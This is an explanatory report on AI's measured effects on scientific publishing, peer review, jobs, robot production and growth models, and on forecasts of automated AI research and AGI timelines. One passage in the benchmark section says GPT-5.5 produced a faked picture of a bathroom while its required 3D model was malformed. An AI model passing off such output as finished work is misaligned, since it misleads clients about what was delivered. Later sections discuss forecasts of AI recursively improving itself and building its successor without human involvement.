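The largest study of publication records, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.4 years sooner.

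The researchers measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then comparing how widely random batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers were 4.6% less spread out than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it crowd into those areas.

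The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Because AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, science as a whole could be covering as wide a range of topics as ever. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, when using AI meant methods such as image-recognition networks.

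*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that papers using AI score higher on both novelty and citations. Both findings can be true, because a hundred papers could each apply a new method to the same protein database and so be novel individually while covering very little ground together. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, found that papers citing AI research generally attract more citations, but that the gain differs greatly between fields and is proportionally largest at institutions with moderate AI expertise.

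### What language models did to writing

The main evidence on language models specifically comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and learned how its word choice differed from people's. They then tracked each author's output before and after their first paper with signs of AI use, and compared it with the output of similar authors whose papers showed none.

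Adopting AI was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mostly social science and law). The increases were largest, at 43% to 89%, for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that AI mainly saved time on writing in English.

The study also found that good writing had become a less reliable sign of good research. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

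The results on reading habits were more encouraging. AI users cited more books and newer papers, and did not favour famous work. Language models may therefore widen what scientists read, even if older AI methods draw their research toward the same topics.

### Why the correlations may overstate AI's effect

Hao and colleagues' threefold figure may partly reflect that well-funded and ambitious scientists adopt new tools early and also publish a lot. It may also reflect how Hao and colleagues sorted people, since they counted anyone who had published a paper using AI as an AI user. Suppose half of all scientists write 50 papers each and half write 5, and every paper has a 1% chance of using AI, which has no effect on output. About 39% of the prolific scientists would count as AI users, but only 5% of the others. The AI users would average twice as many papers as everyone else. Hao and colleagues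 report that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following the same authors over time, but the timing of papers could still inflate their estimate. Papers often come in bursts when a project ends, and the first paper with signs of AI is likely to fall near the start of a burst, so the months after "adoption" would look busy even if AI had changed nothing. In the other direction, the detector misses authors who heavily edit AI text, which puts some AI users in the comparison group and probably makes the difference look smaller. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the current effect on output could be considerably larger.

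### More papers than reviewers can check

Conference submissions show the recent growth most clearly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The STOC committee reports that submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other conferences in the field, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The committee blames AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding them.

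The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and, to limit their number, adopted new rules that it calls experiments. The table gives the committee's reasons and the rules' drawbacks, most of which come from *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists.

| Rule for STOC 2027 | Purpose | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Fewer papers to discuss | Students with a prolific adviser may lose a place |
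| Authors give their names | They must stand behind the work | Reviewers may favour famous authors |
| Submissions are public | No unfinished drafts, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold papers back until they have worked out the extensions |
| A 20–30 minute video by an author | Shows that an author understands the paper | May hurt people who aren't native speakers of English |
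| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it | Help with research, writing and checking | People may word disclosures to make their own role look larger |

Under STOC's instructions, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Language models had just made it easier for scientists to write in a second language, but having to speak it in a video brings back some of their disadvantage.

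Peer reviewers also use AI, sometimes against the rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers. Some reviewers were allowed limited use of language models and others were banned from using them. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of the other group admitted a use their rules did not allow. Because many reviewers in both groups broke the rules, the result does not show that AI itself has little effect on reviews.

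AI reviewers are not very consistent. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. Requiring ten identical scores is a strict standard, and human committees at NeurIPS disagreed about half of the papers they accepted. Even so, AISTATS, another machine-learning conference, is sending authors an official AI review alongside the human ones, according to its *Call for Papers*.

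Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, which adds to reviewers' work. Looking up one reference may take only a minute, but checking 50 references in each of six papers would take five hours. Voss reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 50 invented claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several reviewers had missed. That number alone is not enough to establish how common the problem is, and neither is the *Science* study, because its team counted only citations it could confirm as real. CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the team is studying invented citations separately.

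AI can also catch mistakes before reviewers see them. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google tool that gives authors private feedback. Among ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The true share may be lower, since authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer. Still, when authors fix an error before review, several reviewers no longer have to find it.

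### How cheaper papers could slow science

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 are important, and its scientists have time to read 200 carefully. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the important ones. If AI then doubles the number of papers to 2,000 but raises the number of important ones only to 60, scientists who still read 200 will find about 6, even though the field has produced more important work.

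Real readers don't choose papers at random, but the quality of the writing, one of the clues they relied on, is becoming less reliable. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would disadvantage the newcomers whom language models help most. But if AI also let the field check 400 papers as carefully as it used to check 200, it would find 12 of the 60. Whether the extra papers slow science depends on whether checking speeds up as much as writing does.

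Universities could reduce the flood of papers by changing what they reward. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 on, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

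### Drugs, forecasts and other results

Medicine offers a better test of AI's effect on science than papers do, because clinical trials can show whether a drug helps patients. But trials take years, and early ones mainly check safety, so passing one is not yet evidence that a drug works.

The first results will be hard to interpret because they will cover few drugs. Suppose one in ten ordinary drug candidates succeeds and AI raises that to one in five. Of 20 candidates found with AI, about four should succeed, but 20 ordinary candidates would produce four or more successes about 13% of the time by luck. With 100 candidates, 20 successes would be very hard to explain by luck, but companies would need many years to test that many.

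Weather forecasting has adopted AI faster. Stanford HAI reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs AI models operationally. It also reports that a new model, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. These figures don't measure accuracy, but forecasters can check a prediction against the actual weather within days.

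Bloom and colleagues compared progress with research effort. That comparison would be harder to repeat now because research effort includes an unknown amount of work by AI. Data on papers per author are available by field, but the number rose most on SSRN and least on arXiv, perhaps only because writing is a larger share of the work in social science and law.

### Why research teams haven't changed yet

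If AI is replacing research assistants, teams should be getting smaller. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI had 19% fewer authors than other papers, with most of the difference among junior scientists. But Fourie cites another study that found larger teams where scientists use AI.

Fourie's model explains how both could happen. AI makes experiments and analyses cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of them and needs more people for the parts AI can't do. But AI also takes over more of those parts. The table applies the model's equations to a laboratory where AI could eventually do every task except the leader's, at a tenth of the human cost.

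| Share of tasks AI does | Work the laboratory takes on | Team members besides the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 24 times | 4.8 times |
| 93% | 93 times | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 255 times | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 316 times | None |

The exact figures are unrealistic because they assume that a laboratory can always find the money and people to expand at today's prices. Still, a team can grow even when AI does most of the work, and teams might shrink only when automation is nearly complete.

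Fourie looked for either effect by following 2,279 lead investigators through 36,186 preprints and comparing those who mostly did computational work with those who mostly did physical work. Up to December 2025, Fourie detected no difference in how the two groups' team sizes changed as AI improved. The margin of error was wide, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

It also comes too early to be strong evidence that AI won't change teams. Scientists choose their collaborators months or years before a preprint appears, and coding agents spread only at the end of 2025. Fourie therefore expects no visible response before the second half of 2026. The model's median forecast is that team size in the most automatable fields will peak around 2027 if adoption is immediate, or 2028 with a realistic delay. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, the chance that team size peaks at all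 is only about half. Fourie plans to test the forecast on algebra and number theory and on theoretical computer science, using records up to the end of 2029.

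## How far the rest of the economy can be automated

Researchers are a small part of the workforce, so AI could transform science while most other jobs stay much as they are. AI could also take over bookkeeping and warehouse work long before it can run a laboratory. People who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about whether research or other work will be automated first, and about which matters more.

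In the research-first view, AI companies automate their own research, their improved systems speed up the other sciences, and the resulting technology changes everything else. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* describes this as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* starts the sequence with the software feedback loop.

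In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work will be worth more than automating research. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute 0.4 percentage points of that, or about 20%, to research. About half came from giving each worker more machines and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A machine that could do any job would therefore earn most of its money outside research, especially since companies often can't stop others from profiting from their discoveries.

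The 20% figure probably understates what research contributes, because better technology is one reason that companies buy more machines. Davidson and colleagues allow for this in their growth condition by dividing productivity gains by the labour share. With a labour share of 0.6, research's contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.67 percentage points, or 35% of growth. The 20% figure also comes from decades in which research effort grew slowly, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a 500-fold increase. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth, but they argue that the same technology would add more elsewhere in the economy.

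They also expect ordinary jobs to be automated before research, because research takes more than reasoning. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six of them through reasoning, writing or coding alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. A system that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too.

Erdil and Barnett wrote when GPT-4.5 was a current model, and events since then support only part of their argument. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and, by Anthropic's own measure, leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D, while most office work still depends on people. AI therefore seems to be automating research done entirely on a computer ahead of ordinary jobs. Laboratory science fits their argument better, because someone still has to prepare the samples.

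The two views also predict different things for workers. If ordinary work is automated first, large job losses should come before science speeds up dramatically. If research is automated first, technology could change very quickly while employment still looks normal.

### Tests on professional work

Two tests measure how well AI does professional work on a computer, and they give very different answers. OpenAI built GDPval, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

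| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that experts devised, from 44 mostly digital occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the website Upwork |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average time a person needs | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert, not knowing which is which, rates the AI's work as good as a professional's or better | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
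| Score of GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

In September 2025, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat professionals 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

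GPT-5.5 does so much worse on the second test mainly because the projects require visual work in professional design software, which AI still handles badly. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was malformed. Early agents also often failed to finish projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found poor quality in 46% of failed projects and incomplete work in 36%.

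Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could replace an occupation. GDPval gives the AI everything it needs at the start, and neither test requires it to ask a client to clarify a request. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work such as tutoring and customer service. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

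Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models' work. When it graded GPT-5.5's projects, it accepted 17.9% of them, almost three times as many as people did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge can show which model is better but not whether a client would pay for its work.

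The test allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time, a success rate of 15.8% would mean about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with the $633 that clients had paid on average, and somebody would also have to find the acceptable results. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the cost of using AI for freelance work followed that trend, the $950 would fall to about $73 within a year.

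We can't use METR's trend in time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do remote work in general, because on the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. AI can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it fails at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing the notes in a music recording.

AI might improve gradually across many jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks and much more evidence of steady improvement across most of them. If that continues, workers should have some warning before AI can do their jobs, at least where the work is mostly text.

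Most newer models have no published GDPval score against professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with each other on the same tasks and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with an Elo rating of 1866. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat a model rated 1600 about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't measure how often it would beat a person.

### Who uses AI at work, and what happened to jobs

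Figures for AI use differ partly because some count businesses and others count people. 中财网's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report, says that 25% of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, but that figure includes use outside work.

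An earlier Census Bureau study covers late 2025 and early 2026. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Two-thirds of these firms mainly used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported job cuts because of AI.

Freelance work shows AI's effects earlier, because clients can change what they buy from one project to the next. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In those categories, freelancers' hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while their education, experience and ratings became worse predictors. But AI also creates work, and OpenAI's *Work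 at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

The wave of layoffs that many people feared among ordinary employees did not come in 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres. The two figures don't measure AI's net effect on jobs, because the first covers only cuts that companies announced and the second will shrink when the buildings are finished. Both are small in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

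Companies' explanations for job cuts are also unreliable. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 AI-related cuts in the first half of 2026, but Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports only about 1,200 in October. AI didn't become less capable over the summer, so the drop probably reflects a change in what companies chose to blame.

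Layoff figures also leave out the people companies never hire. Wilkins reports that unemployment among early-career technology workers has risen above their industry's average, and that Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service. Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market described in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* to last another year. It also forecasts that AI could eventually displace one in 11 workers. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) explains that companies have tended to delay automation-related layoffs until recessions, so a calm job market now is weak evidence about the next downturn.

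### Why the gains can take years to appear

A general-purpose technology, one useful in almost every industry, often changes output long after people start using it. When factory owners first adopted electricity, many replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

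AI may need similar changes. Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees spend two years connecting AI to its records and redesigning its procedures, after which everyone gets 20% more done. Measured output per person falls by 10% for two years, then rises to 20% above its starting level. A study in the second year would conclude that AI had made the company less productive.

Early gains are also small when averaged across all workers. If AI helped 15% of employees get 10% more done and nobody else benefited, output per worker would rise by 1.5%. Over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect in statistics that often vary by more. Some users may gain nothing. Wilkins cites a finding by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI work 90 minutes more per day than those who don't, though busy people may be more likely to use it.

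Official statistics miss some of what AI produces. Stanford HAI estimates that in early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, none of which counts as output. Epoch AI estimates that the statistics also leave out most of the chip company Nvidia's US income, and that this omission has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

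These delays might be shorter for more capable systems. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that adopting an AI able to do any job would be more like hiring a skilled employee than installing a new kind of machine. The AI could learn the company's existing procedures, so the company wouldn't have to redesign them first.

### Robots in 2026

Software agents can't stack shelves or lay pipes, so automating physical work requires robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes.

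| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Growth in humanoid robots is impressive but starts from almost nothing, and most of them can't yet do much useful work. Buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Binder thinks they lack good control rather than good hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when someone competent operates them. AI can now control simple grippers well enough to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

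If AI could operate a robot as well as a person can, employers would have a strong financial incentive to use such robots. Ignoring electricity and repairs, a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Even at a quarter of a person's speed, it would take less than six months.

Making enough robots would take longer. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Current output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

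Billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million robots a year, it would take a century to make one billion. Robots could transform the economy within a few years only if their production kept growing very quickly. Denain and Rivière largely leave out the most likely source of that growth, robots helping to build more robots.

### Factories that build more factories

An industrial explosion is growth that accelerates as robots and factories build more robots and factories. Today's economy lacks the workers to staff many more factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

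Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow without that limit, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything, output would double roughly every year, rather than over decades as it ordinarily does, even with no new technology.

A simplified model shows what the doubling time depends on. Suppose an automated economy can produce new equipment worth r times its existing equipment each year, after repairs, and reinvests a share s of that capacity. If new equipment takes D years to start working, the growth rate g is given by

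g = s × r × e^(−gD)

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. The last factor reflects the fact that equipment starting work today comes from an order placed D years ago, when the economy was smaller. The table sets r at 0.8, which roughly reproduces Binder's results.

| Share reinvested | No delay | 1-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 months | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| Half | 21 months | 28 months | 4.1 years |
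| A tenth | 8.7 years | 9.3 years | 11.7 years |

Construction and permit delays matter most in an economy that could otherwise grow quickly. If everything is reinvested, a five-year delay more than triples the doubling time, but if only a tenth is reinvested, the delay lengthens it by about a third. By contrast, Binder finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate, because they are a small part of what the economy would have to build.

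The first doubling would take longer than later ones, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's simulations, total output takes several years to double after AI becomes capable enough. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. The weak-link formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.5. Growth on that scale would require nearly everyone to retrain for the same few jobs, some of which may need rare skills.

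Yearly doubling would be extraordinary, but economic growth has sped up greatly before. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* notes that the human economy took about 250,000 years to double when people foraged, 1,000 years when they farmed, and now takes 15. Going from 15 years to one would be a smaller speedup than either earlier one, though two transitions are little basis for predicting a third. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss an even faster case, with output doubling every week. In their sequence, AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, and finally factories build products atom by atom, which depends on technology nobody has yet built.

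All these estimates assume AI that can do any mental work a person can, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. The Remote Labor Index supports that judgement. It found that current systems struggle with 3D design software, so they aren't ready to run a machine shop.

### Power, materials and permission

AI already needs a fast-growing supply of electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. That is growth of about 15% a year, and the IEA named AI as the most important driver.

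The IEA also warned that strained electricity grids could delay some planned data centres. In Binder's simulation, the whole electricity system doubles faster than the IEA expected data centres' use alone to double. This comparison shows how far investment and planning would have to speed up to match the simulation. The IEA's projection doesn't contradict the simulation, because it doesn't assume AI that can replace all workers.

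The supply of chips may limit the automation of digital work less than electricity and construction limit the automation of physical work. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most capable agents at once. The upper figure is about the size of the American workforce, although an agent that can run all day can't necessarily do a person's job.

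Raw materials would probably slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large rises in its costs would have little effect on overall growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. He thinks switching from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

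Governments could also refuse permission to build. Binder argues that they would struggle to keep refusing, because robot factories could go almost anywhere and a state that banned them would see its neighbours get rich. That argument is strongest once a region can make everything it needs. Until then, a permissive region would have to import advanced chips and precision gears from the few places that produce them.

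## Forecasts and how they have fared

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion or an industrial one, so most forecasters predict earlier steps, which could be years apart. AI might replace an AI company's programmers before its researchers, and its researchers before an accountant or a plumber. People call several of these steps artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

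### What AI researchers and trained forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

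The researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company staff said they discussed it regularly at work and had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. One academic said that raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe it will happen are also more likely to join AI companies, and some interviewees pointed out that these companies need to impress investors.

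One company researcher suggested that people could "put it on a calendar" by watching for AI that completes 40-hour tasks, which was perhaps five doublings away. About 15 months later, METR measured a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen of the 25 also distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Tests since then support that expectation.

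The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. Of the 25 who took part, ten came through personal connections and recommendations.

A pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined the event to be forecast much more exactly. METR (2025) measures AI progress in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

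Eight specialists in AI forecasting gave this threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave it 8%. On the assumption that AI would outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the specialists' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed on how likely the acceleration would be in that case.

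The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. The specialists put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, above 18%. The superforecasters put each below 0.5%, and assuming a tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap. With only 18 participants, the exact medians are uncertain, but the small sample can't easily explain a 36-fold difference.

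The largest recent survey puts questions every month to a panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

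The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's overall estimate would pass 50% some years later. The survey came before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

Small changes in the question can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A similar survey a year earlier had put them at 2060 and 2164.

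### A model that produces a date

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, builds models whose inputs anyone can change. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a simple version in August. It assumes that the extra coding speed from AI doubles at a steady rate:

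months until automated coder = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is how many times as fast AI makes programmers today, A is how many times as fast it would make them at the milestone, and d is how many months the extra speed (the multiple minus 1) takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, A at 20 and d at 5 months. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

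| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| AI makes programmers 1.2 times as fast today, near the top of METR's estimates from its second trial | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| AI makes them 4 times as fast today, as Anthropic's staff reported | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| The extra speed doubles every 3.5 months, a rate derived from Anthropic's staff surveys | 4.2 | November 2027 |
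| The milestone requires 32 times the speed | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Varying the estimate of today's uplift moves the forecast date by 20 months, more than varying any other input in the table. Uplift is also the easiest input to measure in principle, yet the available measurements range from almost no help to a fourfold gain. A good trial at an AI company would therefore improve the forecast more than further work on the mathematics.

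The full model also includes growth in compute and staff, and the effect of automation on research itself. The forecasters then adjust the results using their own judgement. Their August forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
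| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates change often. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). METR's new measurements accounted for part of the change. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

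METR's report on Anthropic led to a bigger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, a test close to Cotra's "parity". They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

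Several methods gave similar dates. Extending recent trends in three measures (staff-reported uplift, Anthropic's automation index and research skill) gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the methods draw heavily on evidence from one company. The February date also comes from the tail of a model that had just failed to predict current conditions.

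Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions went in the right direction but some went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Forecasts from inside AI companies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he calls this a "reluctant view" and says he bases it on public information. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he relies mainly on trends in benchmark scores. This is a weakness because benchmarks mostly don't test the ability to choose what to research.

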